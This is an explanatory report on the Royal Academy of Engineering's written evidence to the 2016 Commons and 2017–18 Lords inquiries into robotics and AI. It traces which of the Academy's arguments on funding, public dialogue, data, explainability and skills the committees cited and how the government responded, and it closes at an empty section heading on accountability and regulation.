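# The Royal Academy of Engineering's evidence to UK parliamentary inquiries on robotics and AI, 2016–2018

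## The Academy, the two inquiries and how committees use evidence

The Royal Academy of Engineering is the United Kingdom's national academy for engineers. Its members, called Fellows, are engineers elected by their peers for distinction in the profession. Between 2016 and 2018, two committees of the UK Parliament, one in the House of Commons and one in the House of Lords, investigated artificial intelligence (AI), and the Academy sent written evidence to both. Between those two submissions, in April 2017, it also responded to the Commons committee's inquiry into algorithms in decision-making.

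A select committee is a group of MPs or peers appointed by their House to investigate a subject, take evidence and report with recommendations to government. Outsiders can give written or oral evidence. Written evidence is a submission that the committee accepts and publishes. The Academy's 2016 submission was published as ROB0042. Oral evidence is the answers that invited witnesses give in person, which the committee publishes as a transcript.

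### The Academy and its submissions

The Royal Academy of Engineering recounts in *The Academy's history* that 130 engineers enrolled at its first meeting, at Buckingham Palace on 11 June 1976. It was then called the Fellowship of Engineering and took its present name in 1992. The government began funding it in 1984, with £150,000 a year, and public money now makes up most of its income. Seven government grants supplied £56.7 million of its £71.8 million income in the year to March 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *The Royal Academy of Engineering*. The Academy therefore has an interest in public spending on engineering, as well as expertise in engineering itself.

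The Academy has long had ties to Parliament. Lord Broers, its president from 2001 to 2006, became chairman of the Lords Science and Technology Committee in 2004. In 2009 a Commons committee recommended that the government go to the Academy first whenever it wanted to consult engineers.

Fellows supply much of the content of the Royal Academy of Engineering's policy work. *Algorithms in decision-making* (2017), the Academy's response to the algorithms inquiry, begins with a page of key messages. Its 26 numbered paragraphs then follow the committee's questions and end with an offer of further advice. The Academy wrote that its Fellows' expertise had informed the response but named no contributors, so readers cannot tell how many Fellows took part or whether they disagreed.

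The Academy consults more widely on broader subjects. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Science Budget and Industrial Strategy* (October 2017) describes how the Academy responded to the government's industrial strategy proposals earlier that year. The Academy led an alliance of 38 engineering organisations, which gathered opinions through ten workshops and a survey with nearly 1,300 replies. The same alliance backed the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Automation and the future of work*, a July 2018 response to another Commons committee. Four member bodies contributed to that response, and the Academy also drew on two roundtables and a workshop on robotics.

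### Earlier work on autonomous systems

In August 2009, seven years before the Commons inquiry, the Royal Academy of Engineering published *Autonomous Systems*, the report of a roundtable on the social, legal and ethical issues of machines that act without a human operator. The fifteen participants included academics, engineers from BAE Systems and IBM, and an official of the Highways Agency. Natasha McCarthy wrote up the discussion.

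The participants placed machines on a scale of human control. A driver has full or partial control of an ordinary car. A programmed lathe does what its operator has instructed. A lift is automatic because it carries out a fixed function with no operator. Autonomous systems, at the far end, adapt, learn and make "decisions" (the quotation marks are McCarthy's). The participants saw no fixed line anywhere on the scale. Later witnesses mostly cared about the difference between automatic and autonomous systems, and usually wrote "automated" for "automatic". An automated system repeats a defined task in a predictable setting, while an autonomous one adapts, within limits, to situations nobody programmed it to handle.

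That difference matters most when something goes wrong. With many machines, the operator or the designer is directly responsible for how they work. With a fully autonomous system, the participants could not say whether the designer, manufacturer, programmer or user should answer for an injury. They gave the example of surgical robots. A surgeon is normally responsible when an operation fails, but nobody can attribute the failure of a robot that has learnt from past use to one person, and this had already been a barrier to introducing such robots. They thought driverless cars would have been impossible to insure at that time.

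They also warned that people tend to compare autonomous systems with perfection instead of with the systems they would replace. If the machines fail less often than human operators, they argued, it is counterproductive to hold them back over their remaining failures.

The participants also discussed smart homes and artificial companions, and found very little ethical debate about them although the technology was closer to use than driverless cars. Monitoring might allow an older person to stay at home, or it might lead family and health workers to visit less often. The person might not understand the system well enough to consent to it. The participants wanted early engagement with the public about both driverless cars and smart homes. Witnesses to the later inquiries spoke of public dialogue, which is organised discussion between the public, experts and policymakers to inform policy. The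 2009 group did not want public opinion to be the only guide to research funding, and recalled that people had once objected to railways and heart transplants. The report records one meeting and consists mostly of questions. Its firmest advice to government was to consider regulation early.

In June 2015 the Academy held an event with a more commercial purpose, which it summarised in *Innovation in autonomous systems* (2015). Speakers described drones that map radiation, unmanned boats and robots for social care, and discussed the markets for them. By then the definition of an autonomous system had widened to include domestic washing machines, though on the 2009 scale they would rank alongside the lift. The government used its own term, robotics and autonomous systems (RAS), for machines that perceive their surroundings, make plans and control their own actions. In 2013 it listed RAS among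 the "Eight Great Technologies" in which it expected the UK to lead.

### The two inquiries

The Commons Science and Technology Committee came to the subject through a gap in government policy. It had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its policy on AI, and the government could not produce one. The committee gave this as its reason for the inquiry in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). It asked four questions:

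- what robotics and AI would do to jobs and skills, and how government was preparing
- how far the UK was exploiting the social and economic opportunities
- whether funding, research and innovation would keep the UK at the forefront
- what social, legal and ethical issues arose, and how to address them

The House of Lords set up its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence the following year to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. The committee's *Call for evidence* (2017) contained eleven questions and allowed seven weeks for replies, until 6 September. Some of the questions were much more pointed than those of the Commons. For example, the committee asked when a relative lack of transparency in AI systems, so-called black boxing, is acceptable and when it should not be permissible. It also asked whether and how government should regulate AI. The committee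 later called the first of these concerns intelligibility, meaning the ability to understand an AI system, either by inspecting its workings or by getting an explanation of a decision.

| | Commons inquiry | Lords inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Science and Technology Committee | Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence |
| Start | March 2016 | Committee appointed 29 June 2017; call for evidence 19 July 2017 |
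| Questions | 4 | 11 |
| Written submissions | 67 | 223 |
| Oral witnesses | 12 | 57 |
| Report | 12 October 2016 | 16 April 2018 |

The Lords committee limited responses to six sides of A4. That left little more than half a page for each of the eleven questions, though the committee did not expect people to answer them all. Respondents may therefore have left out points they held an opinion on because they lacked space. Most of the evidence came in quickly. The House of Lords announced 207 pieces that October in *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence*, including submissions from companies such as Microsoft and IBM, the Royal Society, and the governments of Canada and Japan.

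No one represented the Academy among the 12 people who gave oral evidence to the Commons. On 24 May 2016 the committee heard from:

- RACE, the robotics centre of the UK Atomic Energy Authority
- the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence
- the Royal Society's working group on machine learning
- Research Councils UK
- Article 36, which campaigns on autonomous weapons
- the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

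On 28 June the witnesses came from University College London's Institute of Education, Deloitte, the University of Oxford, the funding agency Innovate UK, Microsoft and ABB Robotics.

One of the 12, Nick Jennings, spoke for the Royal Society's working group but is also a Fellow of the Academy, as Imperial College London noted in *Algorithm bias warning, as Vice-Provost advises parliamentary committee*. He returned on 14 November 2017 as the Academy's witness, in the hearing that the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published as *Algorithms in decision-making* (2017).

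At the 2016 hearing, the MP Jim Dowd asked how anyone could safeguard systems that learn, when verification and validation are hard enough for ordinary software. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need in real conditions. Jennings, a Fellow who was speaking for another body, replied that engineers can prove safety properties of static software if they invest in the tools, but do not know how to do so in general for systems that adapt (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, transcript, 2016).

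### From submission to government response

A submission becomes the property of the committee, which decides whether to accept it as evidence. After the hearings, the members consider a draft report. For the Commons inquiry, five members met on 13 September 2016 and agreed all 99 paragraphs. Nicola Blackwood, who had chaired both hearings, had stepped down in July. The finished report contains conclusions, which give the committee's views, and recommendations, which ask someone to act. Its best-known recommendation was for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science.

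The government then publishes a formal response, in which it can reject the committee's recommendations. It usually has two months to reply, which is the period the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee gave for its 2018 report on algorithms (*How should the Government ensure responsible use of algorithms*). The reply to the Lords took slightly longer and arrived on 28 June 2018 (House of Lords, *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Peers debated the report on 19 November (Hansard, *Monday 19th November 2018*, 2018), on a motion that the House "takes note" of it, which does not commit the government to any action.

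### What can happen to an argument

An argument in a submission can meet four fates in the committee's report, and some of them can coincide.

A committee may quote evidence in the text of its report. For example, the Commons committee's 2018 report on algorithms quoted the Academy's view that combining human and machine intelligence offers "an opportunity for better decision-making".

The committee may instead make a statement in its own words and cite the submission in a footnote as support. In 2016 it cited the Royal Society and the philosopher Huw Price in this way to support its statement that nobody had yet developed AI akin to human intelligence.

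A committee's recommendation may match what a witness proposed. Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK told the Commons committee that his organisation's submission referred to a national flagship institute for robotics, and the committee later recommended a "National RAS Institute".

The committee may also leave the argument out of its report. If it leaves out everything in a submission, the submission appears only in the list of evidence at the back.

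Quotations and citations are easy to count, but they don't prove influence, because many witnesses made the same points. The Commons committee acknowledged this when it quoted the Manufacturing Technology Centre on productivity, introducing it as "one of many who told us" the same thing. The committee also recommended a wide-ranging programme of public dialogue, which the participation charity Involve had argued for in its *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*. Jennings had also told the committee that engagement with the public "needs to start now", and the Academy's roundtable had wanted it in 2009. Nobody can tell from the recommendation alone which of them persuaded the members, or whether the members already agreed.

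A matching figure does not prove that the committee took it from the Academy. At the Academy's 2015 event, a speaker from the consultancy Altran said that the best available robotics could raise productivity by 22 to 23 per cent. A year later the Commons committee printed a figure of 22 per cent for UK manufacturing, but took it from a 2011 study by Copenhagen Business School. David Lane, the Fellow who chaired the 2015 event, and Tony Prescott, who spoke at it, also carried ideas between the two settings, as each sent the committee his own evidence.

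A paper's influence is just as hard to judge when the committee doesn't cite it. A committee that receives 67 submissions, or 223, can name only some of the people who made a common point, and its members may have learnt from a paper they never cited. The case for influence is stronger where only one witness made a proposal and the committee adopted it in detail.

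## What the Academy told the Commons committee in 2016, and what the committee used

The Academy's submission to the 2016 inquiry, ROB0042, had at least 38 numbered paragraphs. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee cited four of them, in three places, in its inquiry report. The account below is based entirely on that report.

| Place in the report | Paragraphs of ROB0042 | What the committee took from them | Form |
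|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 68 | 31 | Public dialogue can tackle "misconceptions" | One quoted word |
| Paragraph 70 | 38 | Government could do more to open dialogue with the public | Quoted argument |
| Paragraph 84 | 22–23 | Funding for robotics and autonomous systems (RAS) may be insufficient | Footnote shared with two other witnesses |

The committee quoted a whole argument from the Academy only in paragraph 70. In paragraph 84 it wrote that several witnesses questioned whether the UK was investing enough in RAS, and its footnote listed the Academy with the Manufacturing Technology Centre and Tony Prescott. Readers can learn the Academy's position from the footnote, but not how much more money it wanted or how it would have spent it.

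The committee cited nothing from the first 21 paragraphs of the Academy's 2016 evidence. Those paragraphs probably dealt with jobs, skills and economic opportunities, if the Academy answered the committee's questions in order, as it did in its 2017 response on algorithms. The committee relied on other witnesses for all three topics.

### Jobs, skills and verification

Witnesses disagreed about how robotics and AI would affect jobs. Google DeepMind expected new kinds of work to appear while demand for some existing skills fell. Deloitte pointed out that UK employment had more than doubled over a century and a half of rapid technological change. Innovate UK was less sure that this pattern would continue.

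The committee also printed an estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford that 35 per cent of UK jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. Angus Knowles-Cutler of Deloitte cautioned that they had considered only what was technically possible, not cost or political resistance. He told the MPs that jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times more vulnerable than those paying £100,000 or more.

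More surprisingly, the committee did not cite the Academy on skills, even though one of the shortages was of engineers. The RAS Special Interest Group, a body of academics and industrialists supported by Innovate UK, reported a significant shortage of systems engineers, who make the many parts of a complex machine work together. Research Councils UK reported that some doctoral centres in robotics had about 100 applicants a year for around 10 places. Rose Luckin of University College London saw a problem in schools, which concentrated on the routine cognitive skills that are easiest to automate.

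The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the UK Computing Research Committee (UKCRC) wanted developers to be able to prove or test a system's safety, reliability and ethical compliance before deploying it. Innovate UK wrote that "no clear paths exist" for verifying and validating systems whose behaviour changes over time. Osborne partly blamed researchers for pursuing slightly better performance on well-defined problems and treating the interpretation of their algorithms as secondary. The committee listed verification among the issues that needed ongoing monitoring, but recommended no specific action on it.

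Some of the Academy's Fellows gave evidence to the committee by other routes. Besides Jennings, the MPs heard from Rob Buckingham, the director of RACE. David Lane argued in his own submission that traditional software verification cannot extend to systems that learn.

### Whether the UK spent enough on robotics

The witnesses who worried about funding pointed out how much of it came from the European Union. In 2015 the Prime Minister's Council for Science and Technology calculated that the EU supplied 80 per cent of the funding for RAS research, and warned that research and industry might suffer if anything disrupted it. The UK Government's *Science landscape seminar robotics and autonomous systems* records that participants rated the quality of the research very highly. Geoff Pegman of the company R U Robots told the committee that the UK would not have its current capabilities without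 the EU's research programmes. On 28 June 2016, five days after the UK voted to leave the EU, Luckin said much the same of research on AI in education.

Other witnesses stressed the UK's own spending. Research Councils UK reported that robotics funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) had tripled since 2010 to £33.8 million. The EPSRC's robotics network said this money had created eight centres and facilities in areas such as transport, healthcare and manufacturing. The government said it had provided £19 million for four doctoral training centres, in Edinburgh, Bristol, Oxford and Loughborough.

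These figures can both be true, because the EU could still supply 80 per cent of the total even if the EPSRC tripled its spending. They are evidence that the UK depended on the EU while its domestic funding was growing, but they can't settle the Academy's question of whether the total was sufficient.

Comparisons with other countries are more useful here. Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK told the MPs that South Korea had invested about $100 million a year in robotics for a decade, and that Japan had just put $350 million into an assistive robotics programme. RACE, at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, also argued in its written evidence of April 2016 that other countries were spending more and that the UK risked becoming a follower.

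RACE tried to show that more spending would pay for itself, using the example of decommissioning old nuclear sites, a liability of more than £100 billion. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority spent £3 billion a year, mostly on wages. RACE proposed spending about 3 per cent of this each year for ten years, or roughly £900 million in total, on developing robots. If the robots cut the total bill by 10 per cent, they would save over £10 billion, more than ten times the outlay. The calculation depends on that 10 per cent, which RACE took from the upper limit of the productivity gains it reported from robotics in other sectors ("as much as 10%").

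Few of the witnesses calling for more public money were disinterested, though that does not make their evidence wrong. RACE wanted the money to go to permanent test facilities, and it ran a robotics centre that might well have benefited. Research Councils UK, which distributed research money, wanted a national institute because good work was being done in isolated groups. The Academy depended on public funds, so it had a similar interest.

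ABB Robotics, which sells industrial robots, complained that the Special Interest Group had concentrated on universities and advanced technology, had taken little input from manufacturers and had therefore had "very little impact on productivity". Paul Mason of Innovate UK said that suppliers had shipped 75,000 robots to China in 2015 and only 2,400 to the UK. The UK's low take-up supports ABB's case, and more research grants alone would not persuade factories to buy robots.

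The committee named funding as one of three barriers to progress, along with leadership and skills shortages. Witnesses including the Academy had questioned the level of funding. The committee asked for a national strategy that would set out the government's financial support, but did not recommend an amount.

### The missing Leadership Council

Buckingham had already co-written the Special Interest Group's strategy, *RAS 2020*, in July 2014. *RAS 2020* recommended a RAS Leadership Council of senior people from industry, academia and government to oversee the work. The science minister, Greg Clark, agreed to this in a letter to Buckingham and Lane in March 2015 and announced a £5 million grant for mobile robotics at Oxford.

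The government never set up the council. Buckingham told the MPs that there had been "a change of Government and a slight change of direction", and asked that the government formally adopt the strategy. Mason confirmed that *RAS 2020* was not official policy. When the committee asked what had happened, the government answered that "things have moved on since then", and mentioned a cross-government meeting of senior officials and a new RAS lead in the business department.

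The committee wasn't satisfied. It called government leadership "noticeably lacking" and recommended three things:

- a RAS Leadership Council, established without further delay
- a government-backed national RAS strategy
- a National RAS Institute, or a Catapult (a centre where businesses and researchers work together), as part of that strategy

The committee cited no evidence from the Academy on any of these proposals. The proposal for a council came from *RAS 2020*, and both Research Councils UK and Innovate UK had argued for an institute. Buckingham and Lane connect the Academy to these proposals as individuals, but their involvement does not show what the Academy itself proposed.

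### What public dialogue is for

Witnesses broadly agreed that the government should involve the public in robotics and AI, but they had different reasons.

Some wanted to change what the public thought. The committee quoted the Academy's word "misconceptions" to illustrate this view. Jennings wanted engagement to begin early so that people would know the facts before forming opinions, and thought this had not happened with genetically modified plants. UKCRC thought the public needed educating. Nelson and Buckingham spoke of building trust. On this view, dialogue succeeds if the public ends up better informed and more willing to accept the technology.

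Others, including the Law Society and the government itself, thought that policymakers also had something to learn about the public's concerns. The Academy also took this view, and wanted the government to do more "to open dialogue with the public" so that it could deal with social, legal and ethical concerns in good time. This is compatible with wanting to correct misconceptions, since people can be mistaken about some facts and still have reasonable worries. *RAS 2020* had also asked for both. But the two aims can conflict in practice, because an organiser who mainly wants to correct mistakes will spend the time explaining, and may treat a real objection as another mistake.

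A few witnesses went further and wanted the public to help decide what researchers build. Luckin complained that AI developers had focused on the technology rather than the problems it could solve. Paul Doyle of Hereward College, which supports disabled young people, described a "massive disconnect" between what university laboratories produced and what thousands of homes needed. The college had tried to bring users' views to researchers. Pupils 2 Parliament, a group of 61 primary school children, made helping disabled people to move and walk their top priority for future robots. The committee was sympathetic and wrote that a strong public role could open the motives behind new technology to greater scrutiny. It quoted nothing from the Academy that went this far.

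The witnesses also disagreed about who should take part. The Academy and others suggested that Sciencewise, the national centre for public dialogue on science and technology policy, could help. Sciencewise had held a workshop, "RAS Policy and the Public", in March 2016, and Research Councils UK said the workshop had identified specific ethical, legal and social issues. The committee noted that Sciencewise had invited government policymakers, academics and industry leaders.

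The Involve Foundation told the committee that policy should not involve only "a narrow range of expert stakeholders" and should respond to broader public opinion. It reasoned that the government would succeed with robotics and AI only if its policies took account of public concerns, so the government should build dialogue into policymaking. The workshop is a good example of the problem, because experts can draw up a sensible list of issues but cannot know which ones matter most to other people without asking them. Involve's objection is compatible with the Academy's request for dialogue with the public, but it is a reason not to treat an event like the workshop as meeting that request.

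It was also unclear who should start the discussion. In its first submission, the government wrote that experts in law and computer science, the national academies, the Alan Turing Institute and others were discussing the effects of robotics. The committee remarked that the government had not mentioned a role for itself. The Academy, one of those national academies, was asking the government to do more. The committee attached a wide-ranging programme of public dialogue to its proposed standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, rather than giving the task to the government or the Academy.

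### The government's response

The UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* dates the government's reply to 16 January 2017, three months after the committee's report. Out-Law News' *New UK centre on robotics being considered* (2017) quotes the government's answers on robotics.

On the Leadership Council, the government said it would "consider the best model of leadership for RAS" while developing its industrial strategy. This was weaker than the promise Clark had made 22 months earlier. In the passages that Out-Law News quoted, the government pointed to the broader industrial strategy and did not offer a separate national strategy for RAS. On an institute, it said it would review whether RAS needed a new physical centre, stronger existing centres or a programme of grants, and noted that it was already investing in Catapults for transport and manufacturing.

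The government offered more on funding. It cited the prime minister's announcement, on 21 November 2016, of an extra £2 billion a year for research and development by the end of the parliament. It said a new Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund would support priority technologies, and gave robotics and AI as examples. This partly met what the Academy and the other worried witnesses wanted, although the £2 billion was for research and development in general. The committee can take little credit for it, because the government had already told the MPs during the inquiry that it intended to use its industrial strategy to support RAS.

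Ministers were still funding new centres in March 2026, when Baroness Lloyd of Effra told Parliament in an answer about a £52 million set of Robotics Adoption Hubs (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The hubs are meant to speed up the adoption of robots, which is closer to what ABB had asked for than to the research funding at issue in 2016.

Out-Law News covered only the robotics recommendations, not public dialogue. The day after the response, the Royal Society (2017) published a comment by Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who led its joint project with the British Academy on data governance. They welcomed the government's signal that it would "draw on expertise" to find the best principles and regulation for AI. Expert advice would not have addressed Involve's objection.

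The Academy later began to organise public dialogue itself. Its *Engineering Responsible AI* includes the People's AI Stewardship Summits, regional events it has held since March 2024, eight years after it asked the government to do more.

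## What the Academy told the Lords committee in 2017, and what the committee used

The Academy sent the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence one written submission, AIC0140, and gave no oral evidence. This section relies on the committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), for the Academy's views. The report quotes the Academy twice and otherwise groups it with other witnesses. Its first 166 paragraphs, which run from public understanding to the shortage of skilled workers, cite the submission six times and an older Academy report once.

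| Paragraph | What the committee took from the Academy | Others in the same footnote | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | AI might meet the public hostility that genetically modified (GM) crops met | Baroness Harding, University College London (UCL) | Footnote |
| 49 | The public needs better education about data and privacy | Big Brother Watch, Information Commissioner's Office, David Spiegelhalter | Footnote |
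| 64 | A few corporations have gained great wealth and power | Richard Susskind, Doteveryone, Michael Wooldridge, Transport Systems Catapult | Footnote |
| 79 | Data may be an asset that needs proper valuation (from the 2015 report) | Charles Bean's review of economic statistics, Royal Society and British Academy | Footnote |
| 100 | Organisations are developing systems that explain machine learning | Michael Veale | Footnote |
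| 122 | How large technology companies make their money | None | Quoted phrase |
| 165 | Too few people can work with AI without being experts in it | None | Quoted argument |

Where the committee cited several witnesses in one footnote, it summarised their common view in its own words, so the Academy may have put the point more strongly or more cautiously than the committee did.

### Public trust, from the evidence to the government's reply

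Many AI researchers told the committee that films and sensational journalism had given the public too negative a view of AI. They wanted people to hear more about its benefits, and feared a repeat of the opposition to GM crops in the 1990s and 2000s. The committee cited the Academy for this view. Nick Jennings had made the same comparison in his 2016 evidence to the MPs.

The committee thought the comparison between AI and GM crops was a good one, though its reason had little to do with journalism. Companies had struggled to show individual shoppers what they would gain from GM crops, and people came to believe that large corporations would gain most. Customers may likewise never notice much of the benefit of AI, because it comes from efficiency behind the scenes. The committee therefore wanted businesses to pass the benefits on through cheaper or better services that people could clearly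 connect with AI.

Other witnesses blamed researchers. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič, of the Campaign Against Sex Robots, said that scientists exaggerated what AI could do in order to win grants. David Spiegelhalter, the president of the Royal Statistical Society, complained of "utter puff" in the media but thought researchers should work with journalists to get better stories published.

A more serious objection was that some uses of AI do not deserve trust. If a company uses AI to mislead its customers, they need the skills to recognise this, and a campaign to build their confidence would harm them. The historian David Edgerton wanted Parliament and the government to give people choices, and warned against trying to make them "embrace changes that are dictated from above".

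The committee largely agreed with the objectors. It concluded in paragraph 50 that the government should not promote an entirely positive view of AI or intervene in how the media reported it. It said the government should build public trust and confidence in how to use AI, and also explain the risks. The report mentioned the fear of a backlash, but the committee did not recommend a more positive message in response.

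In June 2018, the UK government replied with its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report*. It agreed that trust was critical and said it would build trust through its new institutions: an Office for AI, an industry body called the AI Council, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The centre would consult civil society and the public extensively and try to make its governance measures respond to their concerns. This was close to the public dialogue the Academy had asked for in 2016.

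But the government also promised to work towards "a more constructive narrative around AI" and to shift the debate in a healthier direction. This was closer to what the worried researchers had wanted than to what the committee had recommended. The government did not say how it would explain the risks.

### Teaching people about their data

The Academy thought AI made it more urgent to educate the public about how organisations use personal data. Others who agreed included Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Peter McOwan of Queen Mary University of London illustrated the danger by telling the committee about pleaserobme.com, a short-lived demonstration website that had combined public social media posts to identify the home addresses of people who were away on holiday.

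The Information Commissioner's Office doubted that most people could learn in detail how the technology works, and preferred to teach them about its consequences. The committee went further. It accepted that many people would be unable or unwilling to study AI in the abstract, and thought they should not have to. It wanted companies to tell people when AI is involved in a significant or sensitive decision about them. This puts more of the burden on companies than public education does, because people don't need to know in advance where to look for AI.

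The committee left it to industry to set up a voluntary scheme through the AI Council, although it described AdChoices, an existing industry scheme for online advertising, as largely ineffective. Will Hayter of the Competition and Markets Authority had pointed out that few people recognised the logo meant to identify targeted adverts.

The government said it would raise the matter with the AI Council, and that in the meantime each business could decide whether and how to inform its customers. It also pointed to the Data Protection Act 2018. Where the law requires a decision based solely on automated processing, the organisation must tell the person concerned, who then has 21 days to ask it to reconsider the decision or have a human make a new one.

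That safeguard would miss many important decisions because it covers only solely automated ones. Michael Veale, a researcher at UCL, had told the committee that "few highly significant decisions are fully automated". In detecting child abuse, for example, software often advises a person who makes the final decision, so the safeguard would not apply, however much the software influenced the result.

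### The power of the large technology companies

The lawyer and author Richard Susskind described an "unprecedented concentration of wealth and power in a small number of corporations". The committee cited the Academy among the witnesses who agreed. Several others explained that data could strengthen such a position, because a company with many customers collects more data, uses it to improve its product and so attracts more customers, who supply still more.

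The committee also quoted the Academy's description of business models based on the "aggregation of data and provision of cloud services". The phrase helped the committee explain which companies it meant. Neither citation includes what the Academy wanted done about those companies.

In its call for evidence, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence asked how to address "the data-based monopolies of some large corporations", which assumed that such monopolies existed. The Center for Data Innovation, an international think tank, rejected that premise in *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords* (Wallace, 2017). It told the committee that data is non-rivalrous, meaning that a customer who gives personal data to one company can give the same data to another. It also said there was little or no evidence for the more extreme fears about AI.

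The Confederation of British Industry (CBI) added that raw data has no intrinsic value and that organisations create value through their expertise in using it. IBM thought competition authorities could deal with any abuse after it happened. Digital Catapult, a technology centre, observed that few people would happily give up Google search or Amazon's one-day delivery.

The argument about non-rivalrous data is limited, because a competitor that could hold the same data might not be able to afford to collect it. Mercedes Bunz of the University of Westminster told the committee that ImageNet, a large database of pictures, had at its peak employed 48,940 people in 167 countries to sort around 14 million images. Some start-ups also needed a working service before they could attract the customers who would supply the data.

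The committee urged the government and the Competition and Markets Authority to review proactively how big technology companies used data and whether they might monopolise it. The committee did not ask for the companies to be broken up or made to share their data.

The government replied that it might need to impose conditions on access to public data to avoid creating "data monopolies". It also suggested that data trusts, agreed frameworks for sharing data, could help smaller companies pool their resources and compete. These measures could stop public bodies from making the imbalance worse, but would not affect the data that large companies collect from their own users.

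### What public data is worth

The committee's other source from the Academy was *Connecting data*, which the Academy had published with the Institution of Engineering and Technology in November 2015. The Academy describes it as an investigation of how the UK could create a "data-enabled economy". It covered seven sectors, including health, transport and insurance. The committee cited *Connecting data* with two other publications on whether to treat data as an intangible asset and how to value it.

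Ordinary valuation methods work poorly for data. An organisation can copy a dataset at almost no cost, several users can share it without using it up, and it often becomes more valuable when combined with other data.

The entrepreneur Mike Lynch warned that if the National Health Service (NHS) gave its records away, AI companies could use them to build products and then hold the NHS "to ransom" when selling those products back. He wanted public bodies to insist on favourable prices in return for their data. Research Councils UK, however, called publicly funded research data a public good that should carry as few restrictions as possible. Supporters of open data could also point to Transport for London, whose free travel information had led to apps such as Citymapper.

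Two ministers, Matt Hancock and Lord Henley, did not answer the committee's questions about the value of public and personal data. The committee then recommended that the Information Commissioner's Office and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation help public bodies estimate what their data was worth. It also wanted the Information Commissioner's Office to have powers to review the terms of significant data deals.

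This practical recommendation concerns a subject the Academy had raised more than two years earlier, though the committee could equally have taken the idea from Lynch or the other two publications. The government agreed that estimates of commercial value could inform negotiations, but said more research was needed to find suitable models. It did not respond to the proposal for new review powers.

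### Explaining what an AI system has decided

The committee distinguished two ways of making AI intelligible. Technical transparency lets experts inspect how a system was built, for example by reading its source code. Explainability means the system can give the information and logic behind a decision. The committee preferred explainability for most purposes, partly because source code may not show why a system made a particular decision.

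The committee cited the Academy and Veale as saying that companies and other organisations were developing tools to translate the workings of machine learning into forms that human operators could understand. From this description of research in progress, the committee drew a much more demanding conclusion, that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It added that this might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks, whose many layers of calculation make them hard to interpret, until better methods existed.

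Several witnesses had argued against such a strict test. Timothy Lanfear of the chip company Nvidia said that people rely every day on systems too complex to understand as a whole, and that engineers can test the parts. Academics at the University of Edinburgh proposed licensing critical systems that passed standard tests, whatever mechanism they used. Others thought it unrealistic to demand more of AI than of human decision-makers, whose reasoning is often impenetrable too. Participants in the Academy's 2009 roundtable had also warned against comparing machines with perfection.

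A test can establish that a system is usually right, which may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to license it. But someone refused a loan by the system needs to know why in order to challenge a mistake. Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, said he would accept a lack of transparency in advance where the benefits to society were large and money could compensate for any loss, but not where fundamental rights were at risk.

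The government began its reply by warning that too much emphasis on transparency could deter development, and that transparency was "prohibitively difficult" in some cases, such as deep learning. It wanted to balance transparency against the benefits of AI. The committee had already conceded that full technical transparency might be impossible for some systems, so it had put more weight on explanations. The warning therefore applies more to full technical transparency than to the explanations the committee wanted, although nobody could yet produce thorough explanations for deep neural networks either.

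The committee cited nothing from the Academy in the 15 paragraphs on prejudice in AI systems that followed. The Academy may still have had views on the subject, as it had only six pages for its whole submission. The committee's recommendation on prejudice is easier to trace to Kriti Sharma of the software company Sage, who said that research on detecting bias needed more government funding and suggested the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund as one source. The committee recommended a challenge within that fund to develop tools for auditing training data.

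### The people between experts and users

The longest quotation from the Academy in these paragraphs is about skills, a subject on which the Commons committee had not cited it. The Academy told the Lords committee there was a "skills gap for people who can work with an AI system" without being AI experts. Such people understand what the technology can and cannot do and see how a business might use it, but they cannot advance the field.

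Most of the evidence around this quotation was about specialists. Balderton Capital, an investment firm, said the scarcity of AI skills made start-ups more expensive to launch. The Royal Society wanted more doctoral training in machine learning. The Future of Humanity Institute warned that high salaries in industry made it hard for universities and government to recruit experts.

More doctoral students would ease these shortages but would not fill the gap the Academy described. The committee noted that ready-made tools such as Google's TensorFlow were reducing the skill needed to use AI. More organisations can therefore adopt AI without employing researchers, but they need staff who can judge where it would be useful. Research Councils UK added that AI projects would also need economists and linguists.

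Government policy at the time favoured specialists. Ministers had accepted proposals from a review by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, and planned to fund 200 more doctoral places a year by 2020–22. They also planned an industry-funded master's programme, which could suit some of the people the Academy had in mind. In the summary of its report, the committee added a scheme to share the cost of doctorates with the private sector and more visas for skilled workers. It also called for lifelong retraining, mainly as a response to the jobs that AI would change or remove.

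### The 2020 follow-up

In 2020 the House of Lords Liaison Committee returned to the recommendations under a new procedure for following up the work of former committees. It questioned two ministers, Amanda Solloway and Caroline Dinenage, with help from Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the AI inquiry, and some of the inquiry's former members. The committee called its report *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*.

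In its *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the UK government welcomed the Lords report's positive remarks and said it took the warning in the report's title seriously. It added that the AI Council's Roadmap echoed the Lords' message. In 2018 the government had referred the question of telling people when AI makes decisions about them to this council, whose membership it was still considering. By February 2021 the council had published advice, but setting it up did not in itself give people a right to be told.

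## Accountability and regulation: the Academy's position and the alternatives

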